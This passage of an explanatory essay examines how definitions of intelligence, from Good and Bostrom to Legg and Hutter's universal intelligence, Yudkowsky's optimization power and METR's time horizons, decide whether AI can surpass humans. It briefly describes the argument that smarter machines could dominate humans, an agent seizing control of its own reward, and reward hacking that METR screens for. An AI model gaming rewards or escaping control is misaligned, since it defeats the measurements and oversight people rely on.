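# Intelligence as control of the world: how the definition decides whether AI can surpass humans

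## What it means to say that AI surpasses human intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, and also the name for those machines. Since at least the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have asked whether such machines will one day surpass human intelligence, and what would happen to humans if they did. Their answers depend a good deal on how they define intelligence. Many writers on the future of AI define it as the ability to reach goals, and so to control the world. Others include the ability to judge which goals are worth having, which they usually call wisdom.

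The usual argument for caring about the question starts from other animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, argued that humanity dominates the Earth because of its brains and not its muscles or teeth, since human brains made possible both complex societies and the slow accumulation of technology and science. His 2014 book of the same title draws the consequence for machines. In the summary given by Wikipedia's *Superintelligence*, machine brains that surpass human brains in general intelligence could replace humans as the dominant lifeform. Written out, the argument is short:

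1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines could become more intelligent than humans.
3. So machines could come to dominate humans.

It is a matter for history and biology whether the premise about animals is true or whether tools and cooperation deserve the credit. But even if the premise is true, the argument works only if "more intelligent" means the same thing on both lines. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that superintelligent machines will follow from human-level ones, but concedes that his argument makes a similar assumption, namely that there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between different kinds of system. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that "intelligent" should mean the same in "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than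 he", because otherwise people are using one word for two concepts.

### Three things the claim leaves unsaid

The claim that AI surpasses human intelligence is incomplete until the speaker specifies three things: which property is being compared; whether the AI is compared with an average person, the best expert, or humanity together with its tools and institutions; and how far ahead the AI must be, over what range of tasks.

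If the property is winning at chess, the human is the world champion and the range is chess, then IBM's Deep Blue surpassed human intelligence in 1997, when it beat the reigning champion. If the property is learning from experience, Deep Blue fails, because its skill did not come from trial and error. The neuroscientist Christof Koch notes this difference from later systems in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015). Deep Blue also fails if the property is winning at chess but the comparison is with humanity and its tools, because it was one of those tools. If the human is still the champion but the range widens to things Koch lists as within reach of an ordinary person, such as driving, holding a conversation on nearly any topic, serving on a jury and planning for retirement, Deep Blue fails at almost all of them. And if the claim is that the machine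 is far ahead, winning one match isn't enough to show it, even in chess.

Whether AI surpasses human intelligence depends heavily on the range of tasks being compared. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) reports that pigeons with 15 to 30 days of training can classify breast-cancer slides with up to 95% accuracy, and that four pigeons together did about as well as specialist pathologists. Ng calls this intelligence with respect to one concept, but nobody concludes from it that pigeons are as intelligent as doctors.

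The blanks still have to be filled for a system that can write, program and do mathematics, and filling them is harder. Chen complains that many people expect relations between humans and AI to change drastically once AI surpasses humans, yet no one can explain how wide the gap is or where AI now stands. He also objects to journalists who give AI systems IQ tests and college entrance exams and report the scores as if they meant the same thing as a person's scores. Part of the trouble is surely that the people arguing have filled in different blanks.

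### How Good and Bostrom fill the blanks

The older of the two standard definitions comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Irving John Good, a British statistician, opens the article by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

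By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine would perform far better at every intellectual activity than the cleverest person at that activity. Good then reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Koch quotes this proviso, but many others omit it.

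The definition covers a much wider range of activities than Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires. A machine could set off the explosion by being superb at designing machines, even if it would be a very poor juror.

The human side of the comparison, on the other hand, looks too weak. Good's machine outdoes any one person, but people design computers in teams. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) says in a note that it takes about 400 engineers to produce a new chip. A machine might outdo each of those engineers and still design worse chips than all of them together. One reply, probably correct, is that whoever has one such machine may soon have 400, because software is easy to copy (Bostrom 2009). But then the comparison is between two groups, and the outcome depends on how well the copies work together as well as on how clever each one is.

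Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times, and the small changes in wording matter more than they seem to. In 1998 he defined it as an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field", and he listed social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

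The definition most people now quote, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier definition referred to "the best human brains", whereas "humans" could mean typical humans, the best ones, or all of them together. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, avoids this ambiguity by writing "any human". The 2014 definition also drops the earlier list of fields, which explicitly included wisdom. Whether a superintelligence must be wise therefore depends on whether the reader counts wisdom as a kind of cognitive performance. The phrase "of interest" is also ambiguous, because the definition doesn't specify whose interest counts.

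| Definition | Property | Human side | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Intellectual activities | Any person, however clever | "Far" | All of them |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Smartness, with wisdom and social skills included | The best human brains | "Much" | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Cognitive performance | "Humans" | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Chalmers, "AI" | Position on an assumed scale of intelligence | An average human | None; equality is enough | Unspecified |
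| Chalmers, "AI+" | The same | The most intelligent human | Any | Unspecified |
| Chalmers, "AI++" | The same | The most intelligent human | At least the gap between that human and a mouse | Unspecified |

Of the three, only Chalmers tries to say how large the margin is. His comparison with a mouse works as a measure only if the intelligence of mice, people and machines can be measured on a single scale, and he admits that someone might deny this. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is a matter of outward behaviour, which sets aside doubts about whether a machine is conscious or truly understands anything.

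Chalmers and Bostrom disagree about whether greater speed alone makes a system more intelligent. Chalmers holds that it does not, while Bostrom counts speed as one form of superintelligence. Koch illustrates Bostrom's idea with an intellect that arrives at general relativity within an hour, when Einstein took a decade. If that machine matched Einstein exactly in every other ability, it would surpass him on Bostrom's view but not on Chalmers's, though the distinction would make little practical difference to anyone competing with it.

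These definitions also fit poorly with the argument about animals. All three writers mostly compare the machine with individual people, but by Bostrom's own account, humans dominate the Earth as a species with complex social organisation and a long inheritance of technical and scientific work. A machine could therefore be cleverer than every living person and still not match what put humans in charge. Bostrom's book does contain a definition closer to what the argument needs. An entry on the EA Forum describes his "collective superintelligence" as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outstrips "any current cognitive system" across many general domains. If a civilisation counts as a cognitive system, this definition makes the right comparison, but it sets a much harder test than the one most people have in mind.

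### Psychologists disagreed first

This confusion predates AI research. Ng quotes David Wechsler, the American psychologist behind some of the most widely used intelligence tests, who defined intelligence as a global capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and "deal effectively with his environment". The first and last parts of this definition are about what a person gets done rather than about thinking. Ng objects that the definition is hard to turn into a test, particularly for anything that isn't human.

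Robert Sternberg, another American psychologist, made the environment still more central. In *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (1984), he described intelligent behaviour as purposive adaptation to, shaping of and selection of the real-world environments relevant to one's life. In *Can We Define Intelligence* (Cambridge University Press, 2016), he explains that people adapt by changing themselves to fit their surroundings. If that fails, they often try to shape their surroundings to suit themselves. If that fails too, they may leave and select a new environment.

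On Sternberg's account, intelligence involves adapting to an environment, shaping it, and selecting a new one. Only shaping is control in the ordinary sense. A clerk with an impossible boss may learn to live with him, get him to behave better, or find another job, and any of these can be intelligent. So a machine that was very good at changing the world to suit its purposes would have shown a great deal of one component and perhaps little of the other two. It is also unclear what would count as the environment relevant to a machine's life.

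Two collections of essays, published 65 years apart, record how experts defined intelligence, but they don't measure how many people in the field shared those views. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the opinions of fourteen leading investigators, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases. Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking. Others stressed learning or adaptation, and some included non-intellectual qualities such as perseverance. Sternberg and Detterman (1986), in *What Is Intelligence?*, put the same questions to two dozen experts. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, compared the two rounds and found that both groups stressed learning and adaptation, while the later experts also stressed metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself.

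The best source on whether experts agree about what counts as intelligent is Snyderman and Rothman's 1987 article, *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*. In September 1984 they mailed a questionnaire to 1,020 social scientists and educators, and 661 completed it. Asked whether psychologists and educators agree about which kinds of behaviour to call intelligent, 53% said they do, 39.5% said they don't, and the rest gave no answer. Snyderman and Rothman noted that the respondents had reached no consensus even on this question.

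The respondents agreed much more when they had a list of thirteen elements in front of them and ticked the ones they thought important:

| Element | Ticked as important | Of those, said tests do not measure it adequately |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | 99.3% | 19.9% |
| Problem solving | 97.7% | 27.3% |
| Ability to gain knowledge | 96% | 42.2% |
| Adaptation to one's environment | 77.2% | 75.3% |
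| Creativity | 59.6% | 88.3% |
| Goal-directedness | 24% | 64.1% |

Many people considered adaptation important to intelligence, but three quarters of them also thought that the common tests miss it. Sternberg (2019) similarly argues in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* that definitions of intelligence typically mention adaptation to the environment, but that it is not clear whether *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from people's scores on many different tests, captures it. If these tests do miss adaptation, a machine with a very high IQ score has surpassed humans at something narrower than what those definitions describe.

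The figure for goal-directedness is surprisingly low, given how many AI researchers define intelligence by success in reaching goals. This is some evidence, though not strong, that psychologists in the 1980s did not see having and pursuing goals as central to intelligence. Because the list also included "achievement motivation", respondents may well have taken "goal-directedness" to mean a character trait like ambition. Nearly all of them also ticked problem solving, which is much closer to what the AI researchers mean.

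The more recent *Expert Survey* (Rindermann, Coyle and Becker, 2013) drew fewer responses. Of the 1,237 people emailed, 228 took part and only 70 finished. Respondents split about 54 to 46 on whether "cognitive ability" and "intelligence" are different things. With so few taking part, the exact split means little, but it shows no sign that the experts had converged.

These surveys asked academic specialists, and Snyderman and Rothman recruited theirs largely from American professional bodies. Sternberg and Kaufman collect findings from a wider range of people. In Zimbabwe the word *ngware*, translated as "intelligence", means being prudent and cautious, especially in dealings with other people. Chewa adults in Zambia stress cooperativeness, obedience and social responsibility. In San Jose, California, Latino parents put more weight on social competence, while teachers put more on cognitive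 skill. The closer the parents' idea of intelligence was to the teachers', the better their children did at school. The choice of which property counts as intelligence strongly affects who ranks highest, among schoolchildren as well as in comparisons between humans and machines.

### Agent, environment and goals

Definitions from AI research rely on a few terms. An *agent* is anything that perceives and acts. Its *environment* is everything it perceives and acts on. A *final goal* is something the agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal.

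Suppose a man wants to have dinner with his daughter, who lives two towns away. He is the agent, and his environment includes the railway, the ticket machine, the rain and his daughter. The dinner is his final goal, or close to it. Catching the 5.40 train and buying a ticket for it are instrumental goals. We can tell the two kinds of goal apart by what he is willing to give up. If his daughter calls to say she will drive to him instead, he stops caring about the train because he can still have dinner with her. A ticket wouldn't make up for losing the dinner if she said she didn't want to see him.

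Suppose a man is travelling to visit someone while his wife is ill at home. Knowing a quicker connection would make him better at getting what he wants, and it would help him just as much if he were going there to rob the person. This skill at finding means to any given goal is *instrumental intelligence*. Deciding whether he should go at all takes a different kind of judgement, which people usually associate with wisdom. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter left that judgement out when they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

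## Intelligence as success in reaching goals

Legg and Hutter based that definition on other people's. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. Legg and Hutter combined three features that kept recurring. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments.

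That sentence does not mention reasoning, planning or learning, although many of the 71 definitions do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat these abilities as causes of intelligence. A machine that reached its goals through some capacity humans lack would therefore still be intelligent.

Legg and Hutter found agreement among the ten definitions they built on partly because they had picked ones that took a similar view. Even so, their own definition leaves out part of what those ten said. The first is from Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and he considered the fundamental faculty to be "judgement, otherwise called good sense". In Legg and Hutter's definition, judgement counts only so far as it helps an agent succeed.

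### The formula, term by term

To turn the sentence into a number, Legg and Hutter let the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins were biased, a good agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

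The score of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter did not want to settle that by picking a discount rate, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then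 determines how its rewards are spread over time, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

The word "expect" matters too, because Legg and Hutter want the score to depend on whether an agent makes the choices most likely to succeed given what it knows, not on luck. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Answering "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, until the thirteenth round, when the man shoots anyone who answers "Yes". A clever player who has learned the pattern dies, while one too dim to notice it may survive.

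K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, which prints a zero a trillion times, while a long random string has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of program halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

Legg and Hutter needed to weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. They justify this particular weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, and testers mark them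 as correct.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper about decisions under missing data, supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight. The objection has some force, because an agent guessing that the world is simple is different from a test giving simple worlds most of the weight. But anyone who drops this weighting needs another way to weight the environments.

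The weights measure how complex an environment is, not how hard it is. A very complex environment could still give the full reward whatever the agent did.

Legg and Hutter also explain why a chess computer scores badly. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a negligible amount. They compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The basic learner scores higher because it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

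### A worked example, and who chooses the programming language

Suppose there are only three environments, X, Y and Z, and two agents. Agent A is excellent in X but poor in Y and Z, while Agent B is mediocre in X but good in Y and Z.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Y | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
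| Z | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

- A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525.
- B scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.500.

So A is slightly more intelligent than B, even though B does far better in two environments out of three.

But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A card game that takes a page to describe in one language can take a single line in another that has a built-in command for shuffling cards. In the theory, choosing a language corresponds to choosing a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. A different reference machine could make Z the 1-bit environment and X the 3-bit one.

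- A now scores 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2625.
- B now scores 0.125 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.650.

B is now more than twice as intelligent as A, and neither agent has changed in any way.

This can happen even though a well-known theorem limits how much program lengths depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes them by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A few bits make little difference when we measure the complexity of a long string, but in the formula for Υ, program length is in an exponent. In the example, no length changed by more than two bits, but a two-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by four.

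Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that their measure depends on the reference machine, but they expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes its results as "entirely negative" and shows how serious the problem can be.

Their argument concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter invented earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by the length of its program, updates those weights based on what it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. By construction, it has the highest possible universal intelligence, provided that the agent and the intelligence measure use the same reference machine.

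Suppose AIXI is built for one reference machine and scored with another. We can describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. We can then choose a reference machine for the scoring that puts 99.9% of the weight on this environment. AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

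The same kind of trick can make almost any agent look highly intelligent. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. If that environment has enough weight, even the best possible agent can hardly do better than follow the policy, so the policy scores close to the maximum. This works even if the policy is to do nothing. If AIXI's builders use such weights, AIXI can score near the bottom of an ordinary scale, because it never tries anything new.

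These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but he failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

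The small example with A and B is probably the more worrying one for comparing humans with machines, because it needs no traps. People and AI systems have different strengths, so which ranks higher could well depend on the weights. The weights would not matter if a machine did at least as well as humans in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent outperforms another in this way when all computable environments count. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards what the weaker one does and punishes what the other does. On this definition, whether AI surpasses humans therefore always depends on the weighting.

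### A definition that nobody can compute

Even with the reference machine fixed, nobody can compute Υ. To know K for an environment, we would have to know that we had found the shortest program that produces it, and no general method can establish that. Legg and Hutter do not consider this a flaw in their definition, which they compare to the definition of randomness. A random sequence is one with no regularity. No one can check for every regularity, but statisticians test for many and learn something from the results. If statisticians had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could have built an obviously regular sequence that passed them all.

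That defence is good, but it leaves the problem of finding a test. Legg and Hutter suggest generating many environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting each score by the length of the program that defines the environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness conceded that a practical test was "not straightforward". The most similar test that had already worked on people was José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which asks them to continue letter sequences (a, d, g, j, then m). The sequences are graded by a computable version of complexity that also counts running time. But the C-Test only asks people to spot patterns, and Legg and Hutter point out that succeeding in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

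No one knows what a human would score on Legg and Hutter's measure. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but they think the brain may be too specialised for input from the human senses to do well across environments in general. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as high as people.

### Where the goals come from

An agent in this framework has one goal, to collect reward. Legg and Hutter chose reward so that they could test agents that don't understand language, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog. The dog always wants the treat, and the trainer decides whether it has to sit or roll over to get one. Likewise, the environment determines what the agent has to do for its reward, and the score measures only how well the agent does it.

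Υ gives equal weight to an environment that rewards making a medicine and one that rewards making a poison if their programs are equally long. It therefore measures instrumental intelligence, in the sense used in the previous section. The orthogonality thesis concerns whether a very high score is compatible with every possible final goal.

Because Υ depends on reward, an agent that always gets the least possible reward would rank as the least intelligent of all. Yet Leike and Hutter observe that scoring as low as possible is exactly as hard as scoring as high as possible, because the agent must understand its environment just as well as one that always gets the most reward. Υ would also underrate, though less severely, an agent that ignores the reward and is very good at getting something else. Υ measures success at the examiner's goals, so it measures success at the agent's own goals only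 if the two are the same.

Legg and Hutter admit a related weakness. In real life, reward is usually the agent's own interpretation of what happens to it, like the pain of touching something hot. If the agent could control its reward, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would put a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they leave it out for simplicity.

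### Optimization power

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the agent's own preferences instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed measuring how small a target an agent hits in the space of possible outcomes. His method ranks the outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent got. The *optimization power*, in bits, is the number of times one would have to halve the whole space to get down to that fraction.

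Suppose a gardener can lay out her beds in 1,024 ways and ends up with her favourite. Since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, she has exerted 10 bits of optimization. If there were eight layouts and she got her second favourite, two of the eight, or a quarter of the total, would be at least as good as her result, so she would have exerted 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives this second example in abstract form. It also explains that infinitely many outcomes can't simply be counted, so the measure needs a *default distribution*, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent had not acted.

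The default distribution raises the same sort of problem as the reference machine, because someone has to decide what would have happened without the gardener. If her favourite layout had a one in four chance of coming about anyway, because the previous owner liked it too, she gets 2 bits for it instead of 10.

This measure also rewards luck. Someone who wins the lottery with a one in 16.8 million chance scores about 24 bits, far more than the gardener did by planning carefully. Yudkowsky answers that if we know the likely consequences of plans, we can rate a plan by its expected results instead of its actual outcome. Buying a lottery ticket would then usually rate poorly, even if the ticket won.

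A harder objection came from a reader named Robin, who asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, since they also let people bring about unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. In his view it is "efficient cross-domain optimization", so that a rich man who gets what he wants by spending a fortune is less efficient than a poor one who gets it by thinking. (Separating what an agent can bring about from what it wants is also the idea behind *empowerment*, a measure of control.)

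Legg and Hutter explicitly leave efficiency out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the case of the rich man, whose advantage lies entirely outside his brain. François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes a related complaint about experience, that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data.

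The simplest definition of this kind comes from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. He keeps Legg and Hutter's emphasis on likely success but doesn't require it across a wide range of environments, so Deep Blue would count as very intelligent at chess, its only task. Russell states the definition largely to warn against it. He thinks AI researchers should instead build machines whose actions achieve *our* objectives, and that a machine that is excellent at achieving its own objectives could be disastrous for ours.

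### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divide intelligence into *prediction*, which is working out what will happen, and *steering*, which is bringing about the outcome one wants. A driver is predicting when she works out that the bridge will be jammed at five, and steering when she takes the tunnel instead.

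*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement on the book's website, explains the standard measure of prediction. The forecaster states a probability, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 90% chance loses about 0.15 bits, one who said 50% loses 1 bit, and one who said 1% loses about 6.6 bits. Under this rule, a forecaster does best on average by stating exactly what she believes. AI companies train language models with the same rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the theory long predates ChatGPT. The obvious candidate for measuring steering is Yudkowsky's earlier count of bits.

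Separating prediction from steering helps explain why intelligent minds can have different goals. Minds with the same information tend to agree more as they get better at prediction, and two perfect forecasters would agree about tomorrow's weather. Getting better at steering doesn't push minds towards the same goals, so two minds could both steer perfectly towards opposite outcomes.

Critics object that a definition of intelligence shouldn't combine prediction with steering. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have built their conclusion into their premise. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. If intelligence includes steering by definition, the review argues, then any sufficiently intelligent system must shape the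 world, and the claim that AI is dangerous becomes a tautology.

This warning is fair, but it proves less than it seems to, because the definition of intelligence doesn't affect whether Google Maps can drive a car. If we adopt Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, a system that only predicts is not intelligent in the full sense, and we still have to find out which systems steer. According to Reason, steering requires feedback, memory, actuators and persistent goals as well as prediction. Developers now routinely connect language models to tools and let them work in a loop, which supplies feedback and some means of acting. It is much less clear whether such systems have persistent goals.

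Chen reaches a similar pair by comparing six definitions of intelligence, including the maximising of reward. He finds prediction the most promising but objects that it doesn't explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit, so he adds a second component, the ability to gain from one's predictions. "Gaining" may be a better word than "steering" for some cases. For example, someone who stays indoors because he hears a storm is coming gains from the forecast but controls only his own behaviour.

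### Why the human level is not a ceiling

None of these definitions refers to humans, whereas an IQ score compares a person with other people, so a score of 100 is average by construction. Υ is a sum over environments, optimization power is a count of halvings, and Russell's definition refers only to a machine's actions and objectives. Humans fall somewhere on each scale, like any other agent, and the scale continues above them.

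AIXI is at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, and no computer can run it. But Leike and Hutter show that programs can in principle come as close to it as one likes. A program could store what AIXI would do in every situation for a fixed number of first steps, and if later rewards count for little, it would do nearly as well as AIXI. The table would be enormous and nobody knows how to fill it in, but it shows that the theory sets no limit on machines at the human level or anywhere else short of the top. Legg and Hutter add that they know of no proof that feasible machines face a limit that humans exceed, and that such a proof would show that people do something no computer can.

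Yudkowsky argues that the human level looks more special than it is because people take solutions that are obvious to them as the starting point and give credit only for what takes them effort. A program that does much better than chance but worse than a child therefore seems to have no intelligence, though a chimpanzee or a snail might find the same problem very hard. Most of the distance from random behaviour to human performance may lie below the point where people start giving credit.

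At some tasks, humans can already get the best possible result. When guessing how many heads two fair coins will show, a ten-year-old who always guesses one plays as well as any possible being. A ten-year-old can also learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. A machine can surpass humans only where they fall short of the best possible result, and how far short they fall has to be judged separately for each task.

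This matters more for Υ than for the other measures, because simple environments have most of the weight in Υ and people are probably good at many of them. A machine might beat every human at every difficult problem that people care about, from drug design to running a company, and gain very little universal intelligence by doing so. Most people would say that such a machine had surpassed us, whatever its Υ.

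### METR's time horizons

The nearest thing to a practical measure of this kind is probably the *50% time horizon* used by METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new results, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete half the time.

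METR begins with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For some tasks it uses experts' estimates of the time needed. Then it gives the model tools and a program that lets it act step by step, and runs it six times on each task. METR checks the runs for *reward hacking*, where a system gets a good score without doing what the task was meant to test. Finally it fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A stricter version uses 80%.

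The parts of METR's measure correspond roughly to those of Legg and Hutter's formula. The tasks are the environments, success replaces reward, and METR sets the goals. Instead of program length, METR uses the time humans take to complete a task, which anyone can measure.

When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. But those margins are wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its numbers from METR's data file on 6 October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 (released by Anthropic in November 2025) a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a range from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR's latest entry, dated 8 May 2026, puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with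 its current tasks, so the best model on the chart is at the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure. The page has no values for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. METR's chart can't yet show whether growth is slowing, because the top models are at the limit of what the test can measure.

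METR cautions that a 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not mean that the model can replace an employee for two working days, because the professionals come to each task with little background, much like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would often need less time. The success rate is an average over very uneven results. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always solved around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

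A long horizon also doesn't show that a model surpasses the professionals, even at these tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take, averaging only their successful attempts. A test of who is better would have to give both sides the same tasks and the same time and compare how often each fails.

The hundred-odd tasks, which take anything from moments to many hours, come much closer to a "wide range of environments" than chess does. To do the long ones, a model needs to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. But nearly all the tasks are done on a computer, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Much of real work has none of these advantages. A manager who has to calm down an angry client, for example, can't run a test to see whether it worked. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially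 when a person judges the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it.

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If they differ by a factor of a thousand, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of about one minute in some other kind of paid work.

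## Intelligence as control over the environment

Having control means being able to bring about whichever of many different outcomes one turns out to want, while reaching a goal only requires getting one particular outcome. A passenger asleep on the night train to Vienna will reach her goal if she wants to go to Vienna. But she has hardly any control over where she wakes up, because the train would take her there even if she changed her mind at midnight. A man with a car and a full tank who hasn't decided where to go has reached no goal, but he has more control than she does, because he could be in any of a dozen towns by morning.

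Universal intelligence and METR's time horizons both score an agent by the goals it reaches. People who define intelligence as the capacity to control the world seem to mean something closer to what the man with the car has, which researchers measure separately.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) starts from the observation that many things animals and people seek give them more options. A bacterium with more sugar around it can live longer, and so could move to more places. Higher rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello made a breakthrough in strategy when they discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

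Simply counting an agent's possible actions won't do, because different actions may have the same result and one action may have different results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed a measure from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treat the agent's actions as the message sent and what the agent later perceives as the message received. *Empowerment* is the most information, in bits, that the actions could carry into the later perceptions:

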